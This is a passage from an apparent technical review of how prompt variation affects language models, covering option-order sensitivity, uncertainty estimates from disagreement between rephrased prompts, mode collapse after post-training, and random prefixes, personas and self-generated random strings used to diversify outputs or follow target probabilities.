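Reordering changes the more probable answer whenever b is larger than k. In the third row, the model's knowledge favours "yes" by a ratio of 2.7 to 1, but the order still decides the answer. In the first row, the model has no relevant knowledge, but reordering has no effect because there is no bias. Disagreement between orders depends on the strength of a model's knowledge relative to its bias, so one model's flip rate is little guide to how much knowledge another model has.

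In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues tested the second premise with factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They asked each question in about ten other ways, without adding hints. For 62% of the questions, at least one version produced the right answer. If producing the answer once counts as knowing it, these models often failed to give answers they knew.

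That is a generous standard. When Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases, Gemma answered the median question of this kind correctly on only 17% of them, and Llama on 13%. A model with a 15% chance of answering each version correctly would get at least one of ten right 80% of the time. For many of these questions, it seems more accurate to say that the model weakly associated the question with the right answer than that it knew the answer.

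### Agreement on a wrong answer

On another 36% of the questions, the models were wrong in every version and never expressed doubt. This is an upper limit on how often a model confidently repeated one mistake, since its wrong answers may have differed between versions. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the model to say it didn't know, this share fell to 4%, and the share of questions on which it was never right but expressed doubt at least once rose from 2% to 32%. The instruction therefore exposed most of the persistent errors. Seven existing detectors missed, on average, half of those that remained.

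*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar limit for multiple-choice questions. When a model's usual answer changed with the order of the options, it was right about 44% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.85. Reordering therefore exposed doubtful answers that stated confidence did not. But reordering could not reveal errors on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order. Stated confidence on those questions also stayed high, even in versions of the model trained to report it more accurately.

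### Splitting the entropy

Entropy can separate disagreement between prompts from indecision within each prompt. Hou and colleagues use this formula, which works for any set of variants:

total entropy = average entropy within a prompt + disagreement between prompts

The total is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The disagreement is what remains after subtracting the average entropy of the individual prompts. It is the same quantity as the mutual information between the prompt and the answer, or how much knowing the prompt helps to predict the answer. Here are three imaginary questions, each asked in four orders:

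| Chance of "yes" in each order | Total (bits) | Within a prompt | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

On the first question, the model gives a fairly confident answer in each order, but the order determines which answer it gives. Repeating any one prompt would produce the same answer about nine times in ten and make the model look reliable. On the second question, the model is undecided in every order. Repeating one prompt would show this, and reordering adds no information. On the third question, entropy is low both within each order and across orders, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no".

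As with the variance split described earlier, telling the first two questions apart takes several calls per order, unless the model's probabilities are available. The distinction matters because removing the influence of order may reduce the disagreement on the first question but would do nothing for the second, where the model needs better information or a clearer question.

### Uncertainty and position in multiple-choice questions

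The table of knowledge and bias above simplifies Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that option order matters when a model is unsure between its top choices and also has a position bias. They had no direct access to a measure of confidence for GPT-4 and InstructGPT, so their evidence that the models were unsure is indirect.

They found that the gap between the best and worst orders was larger on question sets where the models made more errors. This fits the conjecture, but a model that rarely makes errors can show only a small gap, whatever causes its answers to change.

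They also found that InstructGPT was sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. This is weak evidence that both models were unsure about the same questions, because the overlap would be about as large if their sensitivities were unrelated. InstructGPT's gaps imply that reordering could make its answer right or wrong on an average of 61% of the questions in each set.

In a third test, they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for more than 94% of the sensitive questions. Without the same figure for the other questions, we can't tell whether this reflects uncertainty about the sensitive questions or a general tendency to answer yes.

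Moving the top choices provides better evidence. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then put its top two in chosen positions. Placing them far apart, usually first and last, and swapping them reproduced between 20% and 72% of the original gap. When they fixed the top two in adjacent positions and shuffled the rest, the remaining gap on questions with four or five options was between 10% and 38% of the original. Some of that reduction is automatic, since fixing two of four options leaves two possible orders instead of 24. Still, the results suggest that much of the effect involves the model's top choices.

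*Consider, Then Choose* describes a cleaner test of uncertainty. The experimenters asked Qwen3-8B about each of 20 options in a separate prompt, which gave a measure of confidence that the order could not affect. They then listed the options together and shuffled them:

| Confidence in the top option, scored separately | Answers changed by shuffling |
|---|---|
| Below 80% | More than a third |
| 80–90% | 30% |
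| 90–99.9% | About 17% |
| 99.9% or more | 7% |

In at least 90% of the cases where the answer changed, the answer before or after the shuffle was among the model's top three options. If the answers had been random, this would have happened 28% of the time. These results strongly support the first half of the conjecture. They also help to explain why models are more sensitive to order in longer lists, because the share of questions the model answered with at least 99.9% confidence fell from 82% with two options to 43% with 20.

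The second half is less well supported. In the same study, some answers changed when only the implausible options moved, so not every change requires a preference for particular positions. The 7% in the last row also shows that answers can change when the model seems certain, although scoring options separately may miss uncertainty that arises when the model compares them.

The model's ordinary output doesn't always show this uncertainty. When Qwen3-8B saw all 20 options together, its average confidence in its chosen option was between 93% and 99.5% in every group, even where shuffling often changed the answer. Ordinary confidence was more informative for Laya, a small model that selects options directly. *Maya a1* reports that reordering changed Laya's answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

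### Whether disagreement predicts errors

Disagreement between the answers to randomised prompts is useful only if it identifies wrong answers better than simpler methods do. The main alternatives are to repeat the same prompt and check whether the answers agree, or to ask the model how confident it is.

The experiments below use two measures of success, AUROC and calibration error. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, so a method that gives a confidence of 0.8 to answers of which only 60% are right has an error of 0.2 on those answers. A method can have no calibration error and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and every answer gets a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error is zero,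 but the scores do not help identify the wrong answers.

Gao and colleagues tested their method, SPUQ, on five models from OpenAI and Google. It paraphrases the prompt, adds meaningless characters or replaces the general instructions, and can also change the temperature. It then measures how closely the new answers match the original one. On four sets of questions, its calibration error was about 50% lower on average than that of the alternatives, which included repeated sampling and the model's stated confidence. When ChatGPT summarised news articles, the error was 0.209, compared with 0.406 for repeated sampling. Most of the benefit came from the first five variants of the prompt.

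The changes in temperature make this result hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues chose the settings for each test using 30 trial questions. For GPT-4 on one dataset, they did this five times with different trial questions, and the chosen settings included a higher temperature every time. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and so lowers confidence overall, which reduces an overconfident model's calibration error even if it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. SPUQ's confidence scores also correlated better with accuracy in most cases, so temperature probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the 50% reduction doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the prompt.

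Hou and colleagues also tested whether their total entropy could predict errors, this time using rephrased questions. On 200 factual questions, its AUROC was 72.3%, compared with 63.8% for repeated sampling and 70.4% for stated confidence. On 200 school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 89.7%, compared with 88.2% for repeated sampling and 58.1% for stated confidence. Total entropy led the stronger alternative on each set by only 1.9 and 1.5 points, and with so few questions these differences could easily be due to chance.

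A larger comparison found little advantage in paraphrasing. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of 500 questions. They used five answers for most methods based on repeated sampling. For SPUQ, these came from the original question and four rewrites. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and question sets:

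| Method | What varies between calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one call | Nothing | 69.8–77.1% |
| Entropy of repeated answers, grouped by meaning | Sampling only | 76.1% |
| SPUQ | Wording of the question | 77.6% |
| SelfCheck (support for the answer among repeated answers) | Sampling only | 78.3% |
| Stated confidence combined over repeated calls | Sampling only | 79.0–82.5% |
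| SteerConf | Instructions about how cautious to be | 82.6% |

The ranges for stated confidence cover four ways of asking for it. In the best one, the model proposes several answers and divides the probability among them. With a single call, this did about as well as SPUQ did with five calls. SPUQ and SelfCheck also differ in how they compare the answers, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of rewording.

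The results differed between types of question. On TriviaQA, a set of self-contained trivia questions, SPUQ's average AUROC was 80.3%, compared with 78.2% for SelfCheck. On CoQA, where questions belong to a conversation about a text, SPUQ scored 72.8% and SelfCheck 76.3%. SPUQ may have done worse on CoQA because short follow-up questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning, but Wang and Zhang did not test this.

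SteerConf had the highest average, but it changes the prompt's meaning by asking the model to be more or less cautious, then measures how the model's stated confidence changes. The most cautious instruction made GPT-5-mini's confidence much too low. On CoQA, where it answered 96% of the questions correctly, its calibration error was 0.44.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a much larger advantage for stated confidence. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. AUROC was 95.6% and 93.7% for stated confidence, but 76.5% and 79.0% for agreement with three further answers to the same question. Three answers allow only four levels of agreement, which limits how well the method can rank answers. As expected from the argument, agreement also failed when the models repeated their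 mistakes. All three further answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the exact scores mean little, and the study did not test rewording the questions.

Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence score but kept the answer fixed, the score changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, the score crossed 0.8, a threshold that a program might use to decide which answers a person should check. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a lower robustness score when the request for confidence changes (0.913) than when it stays the same (0.986).

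These experiments support using disagreement between prompts as a warning sign, but not as a replacement for asking the model how confident it is. Varying the prompt is best justified when a known flaw, such as sensitivity to option order, can make a model look certain on any single prompt.

### Opinion fuzzing

Opinion fuzzing, proposed in late 2025, extends the method from factual questions to forecasts and judgements. A program puts a question to several models in 4 to 20 wordings and asks each model to answer as different people, such as an expert in the field or a sceptic. The user then examines the distribution of answers to see which models, wordings and personas raise or lower the estimate.

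The proposal includes an invented example about whether American solar capacity will pass 500 gigawatts by 2030. One call gives a probability of about 65%. Hundreds of calls with varied prompts give estimates spread over 50 percentage points, and asking whether the target is "achievable" raises them by about 12 points. After correcting for such effects, the user arrives at 55–65%. However, a target can be achievable without being met, so the 12-point rise may be a correct response to a different question.

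The method has precedents in the AI forecasting competitions run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The top entrant in the last quarter of 2024 ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, discarded the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. The winner in the second quarter of 2025 also combined repeated runs of several models. In a survey of the 2024 prize winners, 76% said they had run a model repeatedly and taken the mean or median.

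These results support combining forecasts from repeated calls and different models. They are not evidence for varying the wording or the persona, or for using the spread of the forecasts to judge how reliable the average is. Testing that use of the spread would require checking whether the average is less accurate when the forecasts differ widely.

At the time, 400 short calls cost between about $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2 and $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. The proposal recommends the method for important decisions and advises against it for quick checks or plain factual questions. With one call per combination, 400 calls cover five models, 20 wordings and four personas. This is enough to estimate the average effect of a model, which appears in 80 calls, or of a wording, which appears in 20, but not to tell whether one unusual combination is more than random noise. The proposal also suggests having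 a language model look for anomalies in the first answers and use most of the calls to investigate them. The unusual calls would have to be repeated first, since some of 400 noisy answers will look strange by chance.

According to the proposal, the models may share errors because their developers use similar data and training methods. If no model knows the answer, the estimates could cluster tightly around a wrong one. More calls help little in that case. If the errors of any two calls have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 400 calls is only about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates.

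The author also doubts whether simulated personas reproduce the disagreements of real experts, and wants this tested before personas become a central part of the method. Even accurate personas would not measure the model's own uncertainty, because a model asked to answer as an optimist and then as a sceptic should give different forecasts however much it knows about solar power.

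## Adding random text to a prompt to diversify outputs

When a question has many good answers, disagreement between calls can be the aim rather than a warning sign. Someone who asks a model ten times to name a new café wants ten different names but may get "The Daily Grind" seven times. Diversity here means how much the answers to repeated calls differ from one another, so it can only be judged across the whole set.

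An answer is novel if it differs from what already exists, so ten common café names can be diverse without being novel. Quality is how good each answer is on its own, and accuracy applies only where some answers are wrong. Ten strings of random letters would be diverse and novel but useless. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an output only if it obeys the rules of the task, does not appear in the training data and does not repeat another output. Most other experiments in this area measure diversity alone, or diversity and quality.

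### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many would be acceptable. Much of it arises in post-training, when developers train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced how output diversity changed in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One measure, the Vendi score, gives the effective number of different answers, from 1 if all 16 mean the same thing to 16 if none resembles another. The base model averaged about 3.4, and the finished models about 1.8.

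Diversity fell at different stages of training depending on the data. One version, trained first on reasoning written by only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in that stage. Another, trained first on a wider range of sources, lost 38% in the same stage and a further 23 percentage points when its developers trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Models that skipped both stages and learned directly from rewards kept 93% on average.

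The finished models told similar stories in different words. On story prompts, one model's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Despite this loss of diversity in meaning, a judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct programs with each other on a set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in variety remained. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the drop there occurred because good answers had become less varied.

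Post-training can reduce diversity more in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of features such as location and genre. Diversity rose with size among the base models but fell with size among the instruction-trained ones. They argue that post-training data covers a narrower range of ideas than the text a base model learns from, and that larger models fit this narrow range more closely. In their own training runs, adding post-training examples reduced diversity further, as this explanation predicts.

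### A new context instead of a higher temperature

Raising the temperature diversifies outputs only by flattening the probabilities that the model has computed for one context. Suppose a model gives "The Daily Grind" a probability of 90%, "Bean There" 9% and "The Copper Kettle" 1%. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 70%, 22% and 7%, but their ranking stays the same at any temperature.

A higher temperature also flattens the probabilities at every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. If it adds a 1% chance of a bad token at each step, a story of 500 tokens has a 99% chance of containing at least one. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested extreme temperatures on the open model GPT-OSS 120B, counting only answers that passed a quality test. At temperature 3, with the choice limited to the ten most likely tokens, the effective number of different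 answers to everyday chat requests rose from 2.4 to 3.3. For stories it fell from 5.3 to 3.1, and to 0.4 with the choice limited to twenty tokens, because so few stories were still coherent.

A random prefix is a random word, sentence or string placed before the question. It changes the context from which the model computes its scores, which can change the ranking. In an ideal case, each of three random words would make a different café name the 90% favourite. Over many calls, the three names would then come up equally often, even though each call would strongly favour one name. Using the earlier method of splitting entropy, the total would be 1.58 bits, with 0.52 from variation within a prompt and 1.07 from differences between prompts.

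The argument for random prefixes has two premises:

1. Irrelevant text changes the probabilities of the answers, and different texts change them in different directions.
2. These changes favour other valid answers and do not make the answers worse.

Experiments on order and wording support the first premise, since small changes to a prompt often changed the answer. They also give reason to doubt the second, because many of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. When a question has many valid answers, the model's answer can vary more without being wrong, but the model may still give an invalid one.

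The first premise also needs testing for each model. Averaging the output distribution over prefixes gives at least as much entropy as the prefixed prompts have on average, but that could still be less than the entropy of the plain prompt. If every irrelevant word made the model give its safest answer, for example, random prefixes would reduce diversity.

### Random words before list questions

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested the idea on 100 questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked each question 100 times at temperature 0.9, which gave 1,000 names per question, and counted the different names. They then repeated this with a new random word or sentence, such as "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain", before the question on each call.

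The table shows the results of adding a random word to the prompt. The number of different answers is the median over the questions. The effective number of answers is 2 raised to the power of the average entropy, which is the number of equally common answers that would have that entropy. For Gemma 3 4B, for example, entropy rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits.

| Model | Different answers, plain | With random word | Effective number, plain | With random word |
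|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 12.6 | 12.9 |

Diversity rose for every model, and all the differences were statistically significant. But the gain was large only for Gemma, the smallest of the four. Claude gave 16 different names in 1,000 without a random word and 18 with one. The minimum possible was ten, because each list has ten entries.

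Even for Gemma, the number of different answers almost doubled while the effective number rose by only a quarter, so most of the additional answers must have been rare. A user who wants to collect every possible answer would benefit more from random text than one who wants a typical call to return something unusual.

Random sentences worked about as well as random words. Longer prefixes made no significant difference either. On a second set of questions, Gemma gave 32 different answers with one random word, 33 with two, 34 with five and 30 with ten.

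That second set asked for items in some order of merit, as in "Name 10 popular Hollywood actors". With a random word in the prompt, Gemma's number of different answers on this set rose from 22 to 32. The lack of a quality score matters here because some of the added answers may be wrong. One question asked for the ten largest African countries by area, so any eleventh answer to it is an error. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no decline in the answers but did not measure their accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the first premise but provides little evidence about the second.

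The test also does not show why the random words helped. A fixed irrelevant word might have broadened the answers just as much, for example by making the request look less like a standard quiz question. Each word was used in only one call per question, so the results cannot separate the variation caused by changing the word from the variation that would occur if the same word were repeated. The experimenters suggest that random words can be combined with a higher temperature, which is plausible, but they did not try a higher temperature, so the test does not show which method is better.

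An appendix reports that strings of random letters also work. However, the entropies and counts for random strings are identical to those for random words in both sets of questions. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to produce the same four figures, so the results for strings may be a copying error and should not count as evidence until somebody repeats the test.

### A random token before free text

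A random token had a much larger effect when the model had no question to answer. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed a broad sample of the text a model tends to write, to help them change individual facts in the model without damaging its other abilities. They let the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained OLMo-2 write freely after the marker that opens every text. More than 52% of the runs began with the marker for the assistant's turn in a chat, and most of the examples in the paper continue with worked mathematics, explanations or refusals.

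They then placed one token, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, before the model's text. The most common first token now appeared in only 0.66% of the runs. The samples included web pages, program code, French prose and a sports report.

This is the clearest case of random text breaking a mode collapse, but part of the result is automatic because the model was continuing the random token, so a token from program code naturally led to program code. A question limits the subject of the output, so a random prefix has much less influence on it. The second premise hardly applies, since free text has no right answers that the random text could turn into wrong ones.

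Longer prefixes were less useful for this purpose. A score combining successful edits and preserved abilities was 1.09 with one random token, 1.05 with four and 1.01 with none. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the model soon returns to ordinary text after a single odd token, while several in a row form a nonsense phrase from which it cannot fully recover. The score measures how well the editing worked, so it tests this explanation only indirectly.

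### Random prefixes during training

All these experiments used random prefixes only after training. Nagarajan and colleagues also used them during training, in a method they call seed-conditioning. They put an arbitrary string before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings to get new outputs.

Their tasks are small puzzles that imitate one part of creative work, having to make a random choice before writing the first word. They give the example of the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, although it comes last. In the corresponding puzzle, the model learns a network in which each parent has several children. It must then write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent, in a combination that was not in the training data.

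With seed-conditioning, the models produced many different valid outputs even under greedy decoding, where the random string was the only source of variation. Longer strings helped more. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained without the strings produced almost no outputs that met all three conditions, even at a higher sampling temperature. The improvement came from greater diversity, since the models copied their training data about as often as they did without the strings.

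Nagarajan and colleagues say they do not understand why this works, since the strings were unrelated to the examples that followed. One of their conjectures is that without a string, a model has to compute the next token's probabilities from many possible ideas at once, while a string lets it select one idea at the start. They also report that on two of the four puzzles, a small GPT-2 model did better with strings than with temperature sampling only when sampling was restricted to the 50 most likely tokens. They add that the method needs special training and that nobody knows how well it would work for realistic writing.

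An informal test suggests that the training matters. The blog post *Randomness in Language Models* (2025) compares temperature sampling with putting short random strings before the prompts of ordinary models and decoding greedily. The strings did not produce more varied jokes. Two Gemma 3 models did worse with the strings than with temperature sampling on AIME mathematics problems, but better on GPQA science questions.

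Any variety in the jokes must have come from the random strings, because greedy decoding without them would have returned essentially the same joke each time. But the strings produced no more variety than temperature sampling, which does not put irrelevant characters in front of the model's reasoning. The test used only five jokes per prompt and its results were noisy, so it is weak evidence about the size of either effect.

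### Random strings and current models

Geng and colleagues tested newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on everyday chat requests and on stories. In one condition, a program supplied a new string of 24 random characters on each call. The prompt came from *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a method that usually has the model write the string itself. In another condition, the model received a random persona, a short description of an invented American, and was told to answer as that person would.

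The table shows the effective number of different answers per request, out of 256 for the two closed models and 512 for the two open ones. An answer counts only if another language model scored its quality above 95% of the average for the plain prompt's answers.

| Model | Chat: plain | String | Persona | Stories: plain | String | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
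| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| Inkling | 2.8 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

Answers to chat requests were highly repetitive, with 256 answers from GPT-5.5 containing only about as much variety as two distinct ones. Adding a random string made the chat answers of three models more varied but hardly changed those of GPT-5.5. It made stories noticeably more varied only for Opus 4.8. Even with the plain prompt, stories were more varied than chat answers, partly because every story prompt told the model which features to vary, such as genre and setting.

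The string contained far more randomness than the task required, so a lack of it cannot explain the small gains. Each of the string's 24 characters came from a set of 76, giving about 150 bits in total, while choosing evenly among 16 answers takes only 4 bits. The models evidently used very little of this randomness.

Even these gains may come partly from the instructions given with the string. The prompt told the model to use the string for any random choice, to think carefully and to make its answer unique and diverse, and the experiment did not test those instructions without the string. Telling the model to use the string also makes this a more favourable case than placing an irrelevant word before a question without explanation.

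A second run with greedy decoding gives better evidence that the string itself matters. On chat requests, the effective number was 3.1 for GPT-OSS and 3.9 for Inkling, compared with 2.4 and 2.5 for the plain prompt with ordinary sampling. Since greedy decoding involves no sampling, nearly all of this variety must have come from the strings.

The second premise held for the two closed models but not for the two open ones. With a string, the share of stories that passed the quality test rose from 80% to 97% for Opus 4.8 and from 83% to 88% for GPT-5.5, perhaps because of the instruction to think carefully. It fell from 75% to 47% for GPT-OSS and from 89% to 44% for Inkling. Users of those two models would have had to discard about half of their stories, and the rest would have been no more varied than without a string.

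### Personas, settings and shuffled lists

Random personas beat random strings for all four models on both kinds of request. A persona indicates how the answer should change, whereas a string leaves the model to invent a connection between "aYn67" and a story. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) draw the same distinction in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*. They had a model write specifications of features such as tone, perspective and focus, then produce one answer from each. The answers were more diverse than those from repeated sampling or a random string, and of similar quality, across five kinds of open-ended task and four models.

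They also define a transmission score, the share of the variety in the added text that carries over to the answers. It is the mutual information between the added text and the answer, divided by the entropy of the added text. If the score is 0, the added text had no effect on the answers. If it is 1, a reader could work out from each answer which text had produced it. A good method needs varied additions as well as a high score, since two specifications that the model follows perfectly can still produce only two kinds of answer.

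Meaningful additions can harm quality too. Personas reduced the share of acceptable stories from 75% to 57% for GPT-OSS and from 89% to 48% for Inkling. They did not reduce it for Opus 4.8, where 84% of stories were acceptable with personas and 80% with the plain prompt.

Gacha Decoding, the method Geng and colleagues propose, goes further in the same direction. For a story about a dog, the model might first list 32 possible settings, and a program picks one at random. For the next decision, the model lists options that fit the chosen setting. After four decisions and an overall plan, it writes the story. The effective number of chat answers reached 13.1 for Opus 4.8 and 9.9 for GPT-5.5, but the share of acceptable answers from Opus 4.8 fell from 95% to 80%.

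This diversity is expensive. By their count, about 55 such answers from Opus 4.8 cover as wide a range as 256 obtained by asking for many answers in one call. But the 55 answers take seven calls each, or 385 in total, while a model that lists 32 chat answers at a time needs only eight calls to produce 256. The calls differ in length, so the cost ratio is smaller than the ratio of calls, but simple lists are still a strong choice for short answers. They work badly for stories, as only 19% of the listed stories from Opus 4.8 passed the quality test.

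Random personas tripled the effective number of chat answers from Opus 4.8 without any retraining. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is in use cannot by themselves solve the collapse, because preventing models from reasoning before they answered did not restore diversity. That rules out one remedy, but they did not vary the prompt. It is still unknown whether random personas can restore all the diversity that post-training removed, because the developers of Opus 4.8 have not released its base model for comparison.

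Shuffling what is already in the prompt is a milder way to change the context than adding random text, since it introduces nothing unrelated. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes a test in which a model receives a shuffled set of quotations or ideas, picks some and writes a story based on them. The essay gives no results, and I know of no experiment that compares shuffling with random prefixes on open-ended requests.

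I expect shuffling to add less variety. Many requests contain no list to shuffle, and a list of three items has only six orders, so greedy decoding can produce at most six different answers. Shuffling also adds variety only if the order affects the model's choice, so it should work worst with the models least sensitive to order. A developer who wants each story to start from different ideas can have the program pick a few at random and give the model only those.

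## Randomness produced by the model or built in by training

A model can write a random string itself, instead of receiving random text from a program, and compute its choice from that string. Developers can also train a model to give different answers in response to random noise.

These methods are easiest to judge when the right amount of variation is known. In probabilistic instruction following, the user gives a model several options with a probability for each, and the model succeeds if its choices over many calls match those probabilities. A model told to answer "heads" 30% of the time should do so in about 30 of 100 separate calls.

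### Stating the odds and following them

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o is very bad at choosing at random. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A all 200 times.

The error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target shares and the actual ones. With two options, this is the number of percentage points by which each share is off, so always choosing A in the 70–30 task gives an error of 30 points. Across five such tasks, eight prompts that asked for one choice per call had average errors of 43 to 52 points. The error was only 3 points when the model had to write out the whole distribution instead, which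 was easy because the prompt already stated the probabilities.

A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to know or guess how people had answered. Asking GPT-4o once to estimate the share of people who chose each option gave an average error of 22 points, compared with 46 when it answered as 100 simulated people, one per call. Randomising the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description reduced the error for simulated people to 36 points, still higher than with the direct estimate.

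A higher temperature cannot solve the problem. In some tasks, GPT-4o scored its top option 14 nats above the next one. A 70–30 split between the two requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

### A random string and a remainder

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba of the company Sakana AI have the model make the choice in three steps:

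1. Write a complex random string.
2. Use the whole string to compute a choice, and write out the working.
3. Give the answer.

The prompt leaves the calculation to the model, and DeepSeek-R1 mostly used one of two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' numerical codes (65 for a capital A, for example), divides the sum by a fixed number and uses the remainder. For a fair coin, the model can divide by 2 and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0. For a 30–70 choice, it can divide by 10 and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The other method, a rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result.

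Adding many characters together removes most of their bias. Suppose each character's code is even with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is even if both are even or both are odd, which has a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Each further character multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For n characters, the probability of an even sum is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ

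With three characters this is 0.532, and with ten it differs from 0.5 by only about 0.00005.

The randomness still comes from the decoder, which draws each character of the string. A direct answer depends on one draw from a very uneven distribution, whereas the string combines many draws from less uneven ones.

The calculation assumes that the characters are nearly independent. If the codes in each string were either all even or all odd, the sum of ten would always be even. Misaki and Akiba checked 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1 and found little dependence between neighbouring characters. The joint distribution of their codes' remainders after division by 2 was 1.6 points from what independence would give. They also proved that some calculations work with correlated characters, provided the calculation is chosen at random from a suitable family.

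The model must also do the arithmetic correctly. In a choice between nine options, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 45 points with 8-character strings to 14 points with strings of about 24 characters, then rose to 26 points when the prompt asked for 128 characters. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to mistakes in the longer calculations. Smaller models did worse; two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, chose less evenly between heads and tails with the string than without it.

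### How closely the choices match

The table shows the total variation distance in percentage points, averaged over ten runs of 100 choices each. In the nine-way task, one option had a probability of 36% and each of the other eight had a probability of 8%.

| Model | Fair coin: plain | String | 30–70: plain | String | Nine options: plain | String |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 8.2 | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
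| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |

An ordinary random number generator had errors of 4.9, 4.0 and 12.8 points, because 100 random draws rarely match the target exactly. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did nearly as well. DeepSeek-R1's Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of error that is zero for a perfect match, fell from 69.6 to 1.5 thousandths on the 30–70 choice.

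QwQ-32B got slightly worse on the fair coin, where its divergence rose from 2.4 to 3.4 thousandths. The rise is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. However, in 1,000 of its answers, the string began with the digit 7 in 947, and the model used only the first character in 50. Of the 45 answers with both flaws, 43 were "tails" and 2 were "heads", which would raise the share of "tails" by about two percentage points.

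These results suggest that Jang and colleagues are too pessimistic about prompts that tell a model to sample step by step. They attribute the failure to heavy bias in the random number the model has to generate along the way. The string avoids much of this bias by combining many characters. GPT-4o, the model they studied most, was still clearly worse than a random number generator, but its error on the 30–70 choice fell by almost two-thirds.

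Misaki and Akiba also compared the string with randomised prompts, which used 50 paraphrases and shuffled the options. Randomised prompts were the best alternative when all the options had equal probabilities, but did worse when the probabilities were unequal. Shuffling evens out position bias, which helps to produce equal shares but not a 30–70 split.

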